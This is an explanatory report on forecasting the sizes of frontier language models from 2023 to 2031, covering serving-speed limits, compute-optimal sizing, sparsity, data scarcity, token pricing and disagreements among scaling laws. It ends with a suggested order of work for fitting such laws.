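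The forecast for each year is the smaller of two model sizes: the largest that the available hardware can serve at a reasonable speed, and the one that suits the training compute and data.

### How fast chips can read a model

The serving limit comes from the time chips spend reading parameters and KV caches from memory. A very large model is spread over many chips that read their shares at the same time, so the minimum delay depends on how long one chip takes to read its own memory.

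Chips in the same server or rack have links fast enough to work on a single layer together. Nesov calls such a group a scale-up system. If a model doesn't fit in one system, its layers are split across several, and each token passes through them in turn, so every extra system adds delay.

Nesov sets a target of 80 tokens per second for each request. He assumes that speculative decoding, in which the model checks several quickly guessed tokens at once, triples the speed. One full pass through the model can then take up to 3/80 of a second, or 37.5 milliseconds. He gives half the memory to parameters and half to KV caches.

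Let T be the time a chip needs to read all its memory, and n the number of systems in the chain. Reading the parameters takes T/2 in each system, or nT/2 in total. Only one request in n is active in a given system at any moment, so reading the caches takes T/2n per system, or T/2 in total. The limit is therefore

(n + 1) × T/2 ≤ 37.5 milliseconds

For Nvidia's GB200 rack, T is 24 milliseconds, so n can be at most 2. Nesov stores each parameter in four bits (half a byte), so a model that fills half of the memory has one parameter for each byte of total memory. Two racks with about 14 terabytes each can therefore serve a model with 27 trillion parameters.

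| Year | Scale-up system | Memory (terabytes) | Time to read it | Systems in the chain | Largest total size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | H100 server | 0.64 | 20 ms | 2 | 1.3 trillion |
| 2024 | H200 server | 1.1 | 30 ms | 1 | 1.1 trillion |
| 2025 | GB200 rack | 14 | 24 ms | 2 | 27 trillion |
| 2026 | GB300 rack | 20 | 36 ms | 1 | 20 trillion |
| 2027 | Rubin rack | 20 | 13 ms | 4 | 83 trillion |
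| 2028 | Rubin Ultra in the larger Kyber rack | 110 | 13 ms | 4 | 442 trillion |
| 2029 | Eight linked Kyber racks, first Feynman chips | 590 | 16 ms | 3 | 1.7 quadrillion |
| 2030 | Eight linked Kyber racks, second Feynman chips | 740 | 14 ms | 4 | 2.9 quadrillion |

More memory doesn't always raise the limit. The GB300 has more memory than the GB200 but reads it no faster, so there is time to read only one rack. Rubin has as much memory per rack as the GB300 and reads it almost three times as fast, which allows four racks. The calculation leaves out the time for arithmetic and most networking delays, and Nesov expects real speeds nearer 60 tokens per second.

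### The compute-optimal size

Nesov estimates how much electric power a leading company can give to one pretraining run and converts that power into a number of chips. He assumes the run lasts three months and uses 8-bit arithmetic at 40% of peak speed. His estimate for 2026 is 300 megawatts, enough for 200,000 H100s, which would perform 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP during the run. He allots the run 3 of the company's 10 gigawatts in 2028 and 11 of its 40 gigawatts in 2031.

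For the best number of tokens per active parameter, he takes 40 for dense models from Meta's Llama 3 experiments. He infers from the measurements by Abnar and colleagues that the best number is three times as high at a sparsity ratio of 8 and six times as high at 30, or 120 and 240 tokens per active parameter.

With ρ for this number, D = ρN and C = 6ρN², so the best active size with plenty of data is

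N₀ = √(C/6ρ)

For the 2028 model, C is 2 × 10²⁸ and ρ is 240, so N₀ is 3.7 trillion parameters and the model needs about 900 trillion tokens. Nesov assumes that only 200 trillion unique tokens exist, perhaps half of them text, so the model needs about 4.5 times that many.

He splits this shortfall evenly between a larger model and more repetition. The square root of 4.5 is about 2.1, so the model has 2.1 times as many active parameters, or 7.9 trillion, and trains for 2.1 epochs. At a sparsity ratio of 30, it has about 240 trillion parameters in total.

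The split leaves compute unchanged because the model is 2.1 times as large as N₀ but processes 2.1 times fewer tokens, about 420 trillion instead of 900 trillion. By the 6ND rule, compute is still 6 × 7.9 × 10¹² × 4.2 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

### From 10 trillion to 1.4 quadrillion

Nesov uses a sparsity ratio of about 8 up to 2027 and 30 from 2028. The sizes are in trillions of parameters:

| Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Active | Total | Epochs | Tightest limit |
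|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 0.17 | 1.3 | 1 | Compute and serving about equally |
| 2024 | 2 × 10²⁶ | 0.53 | 4.2 | 1 | Serving, at 1.1 to 1.3 trillion |
| 2025 | 6 × 10²⁶ | 0.9 | 7.2 | 1 | Compute |
| 2026 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 1.3 | 10 | 1 | Compute |
| 2027 | 6 × 10²⁷ | 3.8 | 30 | 1.3 | Compute, with serving ruling out a sparsity ratio of 30 |
| 2028 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 7.9 | 240 | 2.1 | Compute |
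| 2029 | 8 × 10²⁸ | 22 | 650 | 2.9 | Compute |
| 2030 | 1 × 10²⁹ | 26 | 790 | 3.1 | Compute |
| 2031 | 2.2 × 10²⁹ | 48 | 1,400 | 3.9 | Compute |

The sizes for 2024 are based on the training budget, but the servers of the time couldn't run models that large at the target speed. In 2027, a model with a sparsity ratio of 30 would have 96 trillion parameters, just over the limit of 83 trillion.

From 2027, scarce data makes the recommended models larger. By 2031 they have four times as many active parameters as they would with unlimited text.

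The jump in total model size from 2026 to 2028 surprised some readers. Fifteen times the compute makes the best active size 3.9 times as large. The higher sparsity ratio multiplies the total by another 2.7, and the data shortage by another 2.1. The combined increase is about 22-fold, or 24-fold with Nesov's rounded figures, and most of it comes from sparsity and scarce data. Nesov estimates that the 2028 model would have about 20 times the effective compute of the 2026 one, whereas a 24-fold increase in size would normally take 24² (576) times the compute.

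Putting the steps together shows how the forecast responds to each assumption. With U for unique tokens, whenever data is short,

N = (C/6)^(3/4) / (ρ^(1/4) × U^(1/2))

The best model size grows as C^0.75, much faster than Chinchilla's C^0.5 and close to Kaplan's C^0.73. It grows this fast only because Nesov assumes that developers will run out of text.

### The price of a token

The cost of processing an input token is proportional to the number of active parameters. Nesov supposes that the 2026 model is Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which costs $10 per million input tokens. The 2028 model has six times as many active parameters, but he estimates that Rubin chips will make the same computation 1.8 times cheaper. The cost therefore rises 3.3-fold, to about $33 per million input tokens and $165 per million output tokens.

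This is a rough guess, since Anthropic has not disclosed how many parameters Mythos 5 has, and Nesov thinks its current price leaves room for cuts. In a separate note, he started from the estimated cost of computation instead of a price and got $25 and $125 for a model with 93 trillion active parameters, almost twelve times as many as the 2028 model. The two estimates assume different chips and profit margins, but they show that the number of parameters only weakly determines the price.

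### Changing one assumption at a time

The formula makes it easy to recalculate the 2031 model. Each row below the first changes one assumption, and sizes are in trillions of parameters:

| Assumption for 2031 | Active | Total | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nesov's forecast | 48 | 1,400 | 3.9 |
| 102 tokens per active parameter instead of 240 | 59 | 1,800 | 3.1 |
| 480 tokens per active parameter | 40 | 1,200 | 4.6 |
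| Sparsity ratio of 8, with 120 tokens per active parameter | 57 | 450 | 3.2 |
| 100 trillion unique tokens instead of 200 trillion | 67 | 2,000 | 5.4 |
| 500 trillion unique tokens | 30 | 900 | 2.4 |
| 3,000 trillion unique tokens | 12 | 370 | 1 |
| All of the shortfall met by repetition | 12 | 370 | 15 |
| Most of the shortfall met by a larger model | 98 | 2,900 | 1.9 |

The number of tokens per parameter has the weakest support of the forecast's inputs, but it also affects the result least. Meta's figure of 40 is extrapolated far beyond its runs, and the direct fit to the same runs gave 17. The multipliers for sparsity come from another team's smaller runs on different text, and the 2031 budget is 220 million times the largest of those runs. Nobody has checked that the two results can be multiplied. Replacing 40 with 17 lowers the ratio after the sparsity adjustment from 240 to 102, but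 raises the forecast model size by only a quarter. The effect is small because a lower ratio calls for a larger model but also reduces the shortage of data.

Sparsity affects the total far more. With a ratio of 8, the 2031 model would have more active parameters but less than a third as many in total. In the Amazon calculations that included hardware costs, the best ratios were 12 to 27, on much smaller clusters.

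### The even split

Nesov bases the split on the models recommended in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, which used runs of around 10¹⁹ FLOP. He calls this evidence only a vague suggestion. In the closest test, the recommended model was five times the usual size and trained for four epochs, which is a nearly even split.

That test used strong weight decay. With ordinary weight decay and the same text and compute, the recommended model was ten times the usual size and trained for only two epochs. The last row of the table applies this uneven split to 2031 and roughly doubles the forecast. The model with strong weight decay had a clearly lower loss, so the even split is the better guide, but the difference shows that the rule depends on the training recipe.

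*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) reports that, with unique data fixed, the best size and the best number of epochs each grow roughly as the square root of compute. The number of tokens processed per parameter would therefore stay roughly constant, as it does with fresh text. In Nesov's formula, by contrast, size grows as C^0.75 and epochs only as C^0.25.

If the constant is the usual compute-optimal one, repeated data has to make up the whole shortfall, and the 2031 model would have 12 trillion active parameters and train for 15 epochs. But the same work finds that after a certain number of epochs, neither a larger model nor more repetition lowers the loss. In some of its runs, model size also grew faster than the number of epochs, which is closer to Nesov's view.

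The Cornell experiments behind the even split also used dense models. In a sparse model, overfitting might depend on the number of active parameters, the total number or both. This could matter a great deal for the 2031 model, which would have 0.24 active parameters and seven total parameters per unique token.

### How much data exists

A 2024 analysis by Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of text, not counting duplicates. The figure falls to 100 trillion if developers can use only collections that others have already compiled, and rises to 3,000 trillion with private data. Varying only this estimate across that range moves the 2031 model in the table above from 2 quadrillion parameters down to 370 trillion.

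Images and video could add about 400 trillion tokens, because the internet has roughly 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video, and Epoch AI counts each image or second as 22 tokens. Audio might add another 50 to 100 trillion. After allowing for poor-quality material and repeated use, Epoch AI estimates 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion effective tokens by 2030. Nesov's 2031 model would process about 780 trillion, near the low end of that range.

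Nesov's figure of 200 trillion unique tokens is still far more than any developer is known to have used. His earlier forecast, *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), cites disclosed datasets of 36 trillion tokens for Qwen 3 and 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout. It also puts all of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, at about 240 trillion tokens before filtering.

Sparse models run out of text at a much lower level of compute than dense ones. Epoch AI calculated that 500 trillion tokens would be enough for a compute-optimal run of 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, using a ratio close to Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter. With Nesov's 240 tokens per active parameter, the same text is enough for only 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

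Nesov already expected this shortage in 2025 but considered covering it only by repeating data. For a model in 2028 or 2029, he imagined repeating 100 trillion tokens 14 times and doubted that this would work well. The even split is new in the 2026 forecast and accounts for the difference between 370 trillion and 1.4 quadrillion parameters in 2031.

### Objections to the forecast

One commenter recommended the Farseer law over Chinchilla's because its optimal number of tokens per parameter rises with compute. Nesov replied that he doesn't use either formula for the loss, but takes measured ratios and assumes they stay roughly constant. His ratio of 240 tokens per parameter is already twelve times Chinchilla's 20. The commenter then found that the Chinchilla formula explains 99.17% of the variance in Farseer's own runs, but that its errors follow a pattern chance would almost never produce,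 which suggests that the ratio does rise. The commenter may well be right, but doubling the ratio in Nesov's formula lowers the 2031 forecast by only 16%.

The same commenter had also argued for higher sparsity. Nesov answered that sparser models need more tokens per active parameter, so scarce data reduces their advantage. He added that when memory fixes the total size, a developer with enough compute gets a better model by making more of the parameters active. He thinks Chinese developers choose very sparse models because they lack the compute to train and serve models with more active parameters. The commenter became more open to lower sparsity for the largest models, but pointed out that outsiders don't know how much data the leading companies have, including images, video and code collected from users.

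Another objection is that the serving limit may be too low. Nesov assumes that all the experts in a layer stay within one scale-up system, but DeepSeek-V3 already spreads them across several servers. This method, called wide expert parallelism, lets a model use more memory than his limit allows. Nesov accepts that it is possible, but doubts that it could keep models fast and cheap if they are too big for a few of these enormous scale-up systems. Since compute is the tighter limit from 2028, a higher serving limit wouldn't change his later forecasts unless developers also chose greater sparsity.

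A hardware delay would matter more. Another commenter mentioned a report that the Kyber rack would miss the launch of Rubin Ultra. Without the larger rack, the 2027 limit of 83 trillion parameters could still apply in 2028, and the 240-trillion-parameter model wouldn't fit.

Nesov also thinks the largest models will probably reach his estimated sizes. He argues that extra inactive parameters have little downside until they make a model harder to serve, so developers have little reason to stop well short of the limit. The evidence from recent history is mixed. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* describes how heavy demand after GPT-4 led developers to overtrain smaller models, and Nesov's compute-optimal formula doesn't account for this motive.

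Nesov's formula also leaves out reinforcement learning (RL) and the supply of training environments. He includes RL in the forecast only as a reason to want fast generation. One reader suggested that if RL came to dominate training, the best models might be much smaller than pretraining laws imply. Nesov replied that RL must have its own compute-optimal size, but that researchers were still working out how to make RL stable at scale. If RL took half of the 2031 budget, his formula would give 28 trillion active parameters and about 850 trillion in total. RL might take less than half, because he allots only about a quarter of the company's computing power to pretraining.

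### Training compute so far

Nesov's compute figures agree fairly well with independent ones. In 2024, Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, which is twice Nesov's figure for that year. Epoch AI expected such a run to need about 6 gigawatts and Nesov assumes 7, so they disagree mainly about how long the run would last. Epoch AI assumed 216 days, three times the length of Llama 3's 72-day run, while Nesov assumes three months.

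Epoch AI also looked at which constraint would stop growth first. Power would allow runs of 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP if a company trained across several sites, and chip production would allow 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰. Delays in passing data through the layers of a huge model would limit runs only at 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP or more. All of Nesov's budgets are below the upper ends of these ranges.

Our World in Data publishes Epoch AI's estimate that training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the highest figure in the database. Nesov's figure for 2026 is about 40% higher, at 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The difference is well within the uncertainty. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* explains that even the figures in the most confident class may be wrong by a factor of three, and that the total includes fine-tuning as well as pretraining. About half of the notable models have no compute estimate, including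 many of the newest leading ones, so some other model may have used more.

The number of chips supports a similar figure. According to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman called Astra the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs. At the speed Nesov uses for Blackwell chips, 100,000 of them would deliver 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in three months at 40% utilisation. Nobody has disclosed how long the run took or how much of it was pretraining. Huang also mentioned plans for 400,000 GPUs, which would match Nesov's assumption for 2027 if they are also Blackwell chips.

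The compute used for notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. If growth continues at that rate from Astra, compute would reach 1.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2028, close to Nesov's estimate of 2 × 10²⁸. By 2031 it would reach 1.4 × 10³⁰ FLOP, more than six times Nesov's estimate for that year, because he expects growth to slow.

A company may also choose not to train the largest model it can. Epoch AI's Josh You estimated in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have used about half of the roughly 500,000 GPUs OpenAI then had for three months. OpenAI once released a flagship trained with less compute than an earlier model, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*.

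### What is known about current sizes

Compute estimates don't reveal a model's size, and Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* notes that OpenAI has not disclosed Astra's. A commenter on Nesov's forecast repeated a rumour that GPT-6 would have 10 trillion parameters. The figure of 1.8 trillion for GPT-4, which Nesov uses to check his 2023 estimate, is also a rumour.

Developers of open models publish exact parameter counts, which anyone can check against the released model. The only figures for Grok come from Elon Musk's public statements. Free Press Journal's *Grok 4.5 Enters Private Beta At SpaceX & Tesla* reports a base model of 1.5 trillion parameters, and 凤凰网's *马斯克：Grok 4.6训练进入最后阶段，2万亿参数模型下周完成初步训练* (2026) reports 2 trillion for Grok 4.6. Musk gave a figure of 6 trillion for Grok 5 in November 2025, and in April 2026 he spoke of models with 6 and 10 trillion parameters in training. He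 has not said which one will become Grok 5, which was still unreleased in early December, according to 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026).

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates the undisclosed size of a model from how well it answers questions about obscure facts. A model can't work out the founding year of a minor museum by reasoning, so it has to store the year in its parameters. Li removed the ambiguous questions from a set of 1,400 and tested 93 open models of known size on the remaining 1,311. Each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score. For sparse models, the number of total parameters predicted the score better than the number of active parameters did.

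| Model | Total parameters | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | Developer's technical report |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | Developer's technical report |
| Grok 4.6 | 2 trillion | Musk's statement |
| Grok 5 | 6 or 10 trillion | Musk's statements, model unreleased |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.7 trillion (1.5 to 15.1) | Li's estimate |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.5 trillion (1.1 to 11.2) | Li's estimate |

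The ranges in brackets are 90% intervals, and above a trillion parameters they are probably too narrow, because only two open models of that size were available for calibration. The estimates are also too low for models that often refuse to answer. Li's estimate for Claude Opus 4.8 is 236 billion parameters, about a quarter of the estimate for the older Opus 4.5, and Li attributes the drop to more frequent refusals. Li's estimate for Grok 4 is 2.0 trillion, with a range of 0.6 to 6.3 trillion, and a statement by Musk allows a rough check. He described Grok 5's 6 trillion parameters as double the base of Grok 3 and Grok 4, which implies 3 trillion for Grok 4.

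Nesov's figure of 10 trillion total parameters for 2026 is within Li's ranges for GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, but is two to three times Li's central estimates. It equals the size of the larger of Musk's two models in training. Nesov's figure for active parameters is harder to check, because the leading American companies rarely disclose that number and Li's method mainly measures the total. Open models provide little help, since Kimi K3 activates 104 billion parameters, less than a tenth of the 1.3 trillion in Nesov's 2026 model.

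## One training budget put through each law

A budget of 10²⁶ FLOP is about two and a half times what Meta spent on Llama 3 405B. Some laws amount to a fixed number of tokens per active parameter, r, and for these the best active size is

N = √(C/6r)

The other laws need their fitted constants. The comparison rests on these assumptions:

- The budget covers one pretraining run, and the 6ND rule holds. Unless a row states otherwise, fresh text is unlimited and the aim is the lowest loss.
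- The ratio of 20 is the Chinchilla rule, and 40 is Meta's result for Llama 3. The ratios of 120 and 240 for sparse models come from Nesov's *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (2026).
- The Amazon row uses the constants published in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, with experts a quarter of the usual width.
- The row for scarce text splits the shortfall evenly between a larger model and more epochs, as Nesov does.
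- The row for heavy use keeps the loss of the refitted Chinchilla optimum and adds 100 trillion tokens of use. It minimises total compute by the method of Sardana and colleagues, so its training compute is not exactly 10²⁶.
- The reinforcement learning (RL) row borrows its 28% share from the chess experiments.
- The row for many attempts uses the inference budget in Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*: 140 billion FLOP per token of the answer, summed over all attempts.

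| Law or assumption | Active parameters | Total parameters | Tokens processed | Tokens per active parameter | Budget relative to the largest fitted run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 35 trillion | 35 trillion | 0.5 trillion | 0.01 | about 80,000 times |
| Chinchilla formula, original constants | 424 billion | 424 billion | 39 trillion | 93 | 30,000 |
| Chinchilla formula, refitted constants | 1.02 trillion | 1.02 trillion | 16 trillion | 16 | 30,000 |
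| Ratio of 20 | 913 billion | 913 billion | 18 trillion | 20 | 30,000 |
| Ratio of 40 | 645 billion | 645 billion | 26 trillion | 40 | 10,000 |
| Ratio of 120, sparsity ratio 8 | 373 billion | 3.0 trillion | 45 trillion | 120 | 100,000 |
| Ratio of 240, sparsity ratio 30 | 264 billion | 7.9 trillion | 63 trillion | 240 | 100,000 |
| Amazon law, sparsity ratio 30 | 1.2 trillion | 36 trillion | 14 trillion | 12 | 120,000 |
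| Ratio of 240, sparsity ratio 30, only 10 trillion unique tokens | 663 billion | 20 trillion | 25 trillion (2.5 epochs) | 38 | 3 million |
| Refitted constants, 100 trillion tokens of use | 504 billion | 504 billion | 42 trillion | 83 | 30,000 |
| Refitted constants, 28% of compute for RL | 858 billion | 858 billion | 14 trillion | 16 | 100,000 (chess) |
| Many attempts, 140 billion FLOP per token | at most 70 billion | at most 70 billion | at least 238 trillion | at least 3,400 | – |

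Every row with a number in the last column is an extrapolation by a factor of at least 10,000. The rule of 20 has the best support at larger scale because Chinchilla, which followed it, outperformed Gopher, but that was one comparison at 1/170 of this budget.

The Kaplan row is too far outside the law's range to use. Kaplan and colleagues expected their law to fail at around 10⁴ petaflop-days, or 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, with about a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens. Beyond that point, it predicts a lower loss than training on so little text could reach. They thought this estimate might be off by a factor of ten either way, but the budget of 10²⁶ FLOP is more than a hundred times higher than the estimate. Their separate formula for tokens gives 870 billion at this budget instead of 480 billion. The difference arises mainly because their law measures compute at very small batch sizes, and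 training at the batch size they recommend takes twice as much compute.

The last row needs no fit, because a model with more than 70 billion parameters can't afford even one attempt within the limit.

### Which way each constraint pushes

| Change | Active size | Total size | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| More use after release | Down | Down | Follows from the loss formula; tested on models up to 6 billion parameters |
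| More attempts per question | Down | Down | Tested below 1 billion parameters; weaker when memory costs count |
| Greater sparsity, unlimited memory | Down | Up | Two sets of experiments at fixed compute |
| Limited memory | Up, because the model becomes less sparse | Down | Follows from the sparse laws |
| Some compute goes to RL | Slightly down | Slightly down | Chess models only |
| Scarce unique text | Disputed | Disputed | Depends on the training recipe |
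| Few training environments | Unmeasured | Unmeasured | No experiment has varied both at equal compute |

Under the refitted law, heavy use halves the best model size, from 1.02 trillion parameters to 504 billion. Training the smaller model takes 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP instead of 10²⁶, but training and use together take 25% less. With a quadrillion tokens of use, the best size falls to about 305 billion parameters and the training text grows to 142 trillion tokens. That is 466 tokens per parameter, a range in which Sardana and colleagues found that the usual fits overestimate the benefit of extra text.

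Memory limits on older hardware would have changed the sparse rows. Nesov estimates that a 2024 server could run a model with at most 1.1 trillion total parameters at a reasonable speed, too few for the 3-trillion-parameter model. At 1.1 trillion, keeping the sparsity ratio at 8 would have left only 138 billion active parameters and required 121 trillion training tokens, or 880 per active parameter, so activating a larger share of the model would have been better.

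The dispute over scarce text is clearest for the refitted dense model, which needs 16 trillion tokens. If only 10 trillion exist, splitting the shortfall evenly between a larger model and repeated text raises the best size from 1.02 to 1.3 trillion parameters. The law from Muennighoff and colleagues, with its published constants for repetition added to the refitted formula, lowers the best size to about 950 billion. The two answers are still close because the shortfall is small. In the sparse row, the model needs more than six times the text available, and the active size is 264 billion parameters if repetition makes up the whole shortfall and 663 billion with the even split.

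Bryant and Liu's law would add a ceiling, and strong weight decay like that of Kim and colleagues might raise it. Neither group's constants can determine where the ceiling would be for a language model trained on 10 trillion tokens.

The calculation has no row for training environments, because no law yet links their number to the best model size.

### The assumptions that move the answer most

Limiting the cost of an answer reduces the model's active size from about a trillion parameters to 70 billion or fewer. This is the largest change to active size in the table, excluding the Kaplan row.

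Sparsity has the largest effect on total size. Going from a dense model with a ratio of 20 to a sparse one with a ratio of 240 cuts the active parameters to less than a third but multiplies the total by almost nine.

The laws for sparse models differ most importantly in whether the best number of tokens per active parameter stays constant as compute grows. Nesov assumes that it does. Under the Amazon law, it falls by about half with each tenfold increase in compute. At 10²² FLOP the two nearly agree, with 240 tokens per active parameter at a sparsity ratio of 30 and 226 at a ratio of 32. By 10²⁶ FLOP they differ by a factor of 20, so the recommended sizes differ by a factor of 4.5. Small runs that fit both laws can't show which is right.

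### Three kinds of disagreement

The refitted Chinchilla model, the model for heavy use and the model for many attempts differ in size because they serve different aims. The first gives the lowest loss for the training budget, the second gives the same loss at the lowest lifetime cost, and the third has to stay within a fixed cost per answer. More experiments would make each size estimate more accurate, but the estimates would still differ. A forecaster predicting the size of companies' models therefore has to guess which of these aims the companies have.

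**A different training recipe.** Two laws can disagree because the models behind them were trained differently, and each can be right for its own models. A list of published exponents compiled by Czech and colleagues includes three fits for the OLMo family of open models, all made by the direct method on web text. Among these, the best size grows with training compute C as C^0.458 for an ordinary transformer and as C^0.554 for a design that replaces attention entirely. If both designs had the same best size at 10²¹ FLOP, their best sizes would differ threefold at 10²⁶. The kind of data matters as much. In another study on the list, the exponent is 0.47 for language and 0.37 for vision. Training recipes also explain part of the dispute over scarce text, because weight decay changes how much harm repetition does.

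**Error in the fit.** The Chinchilla experiment had one objective and nearly one recipe, but its three methods still give very different model sizes for 10²⁶ FLOP. Interpolating between Hoffmann and colleagues' published projections gives about 890 billion parameters from the training curves and 800 billion from the IsoFLOP curves. Their fitted formula gives 424 billion because the optimizer used to fit it stopped early.

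Later fits of the same data go even higher. Czech and colleagues fitted the 217 runs below 10²¹ FLOP and got 2.3 trillion parameters with squared error, 2.1 trillion with a Huber penalty and 2.0 trillion with squared error on the logarithm of the loss. Besiroglu and colleagues fitted 240 runs, including larger ones, and got 1.02 trillion. The choice of runs therefore seems to matter more than the measure of error.

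A confidence interval from a single fit leaves out most of this uncertainty. Besiroglu and colleagues report a standard error of 0.018 for the size exponent. If their law is exactly right at 10²¹ FLOP, an 80% interval for the model's size at 10²⁶ FLOP runs from about 0.8 to 1.3 trillion parameters. The sizes predicted by the fits to the smaller runs are well outside that interval.

The two sparse laws probably differ partly because the teams used different text and model designs, and partly because of error in the fits. Both results come from budgets of about 10²¹ FLOP or less. Fitting both formulas to the same set of runs would separate the two causes.

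### A working order

1. **State the objective.** A developer should decide first whether to aim for the lowest loss, the lowest lifetime cost at a given quality, or the highest success rate at a given cost per answer. A forecaster should write down which objective the forecast assumes for other companies.

2. **Find the binding constraint.** Calculate the unconstrained optimum, then compare what it needs with what is available. The sparse model with a ratio of 240 needs 63 trillion tokens and memory for 7.9 trillion parameters. With 10 trillion tokens text is the limit, while on a 2024 server it is memory. Relaxing a limit that doesn't bind changes nothing, so it makes sense to spend effort on measuring the one that does.

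3. **Fit on the recipe to be used.** The small runs should have the architecture, text mixture, weight decay and learning-rate schedule of the large one. Bryant and Liu reduced each published dataset to a single recipe before fitting it, because a change of recipe changes the constants. The runs also have to surround the optimum. Czech and colleagues discarded any compute budget with fewer than six usable runs or without a statistically clear upward curve, and removed runs that lay much further out on one side of the minimum than on the other.

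4. **Try more than one functional form.** Fit each one to the cheaper runs and test it on the most expensive tenth. In tests of this kind and similar ones that held back the largest datasets, Bryant and Liu's law had the lowest typical error in 16 of 18 cases, and other laws won the remaining two. Even a form that wins such a test may fail at 10,000 times the compute, so where two forms both predict the held-out runs well, keep both answers. It also helps to publish the optimizer, the starting values and the measure of error. According to Czech and colleagues, more than half of the 50-odd papers in the survey by Li and colleagues leave out some of these.

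5. **Report a range.** Refitting each law to random resamples of the runs shows the statistical error, and Bryant and Liu did this 200 times for each one. The range should then be widened to cover the different forms and choices of runs. For a dense model at 10²⁶ FLOP with the lowest loss as the aim, extending Meta's fitted trend gives 600 billion parameters, and the highest Chinchilla refit gives 2.3 trillion. A developer who chose 1.2 trillion would be within about a factor of two of either end. By the refitted constants, a twofold error wastes around 16% of the compute.
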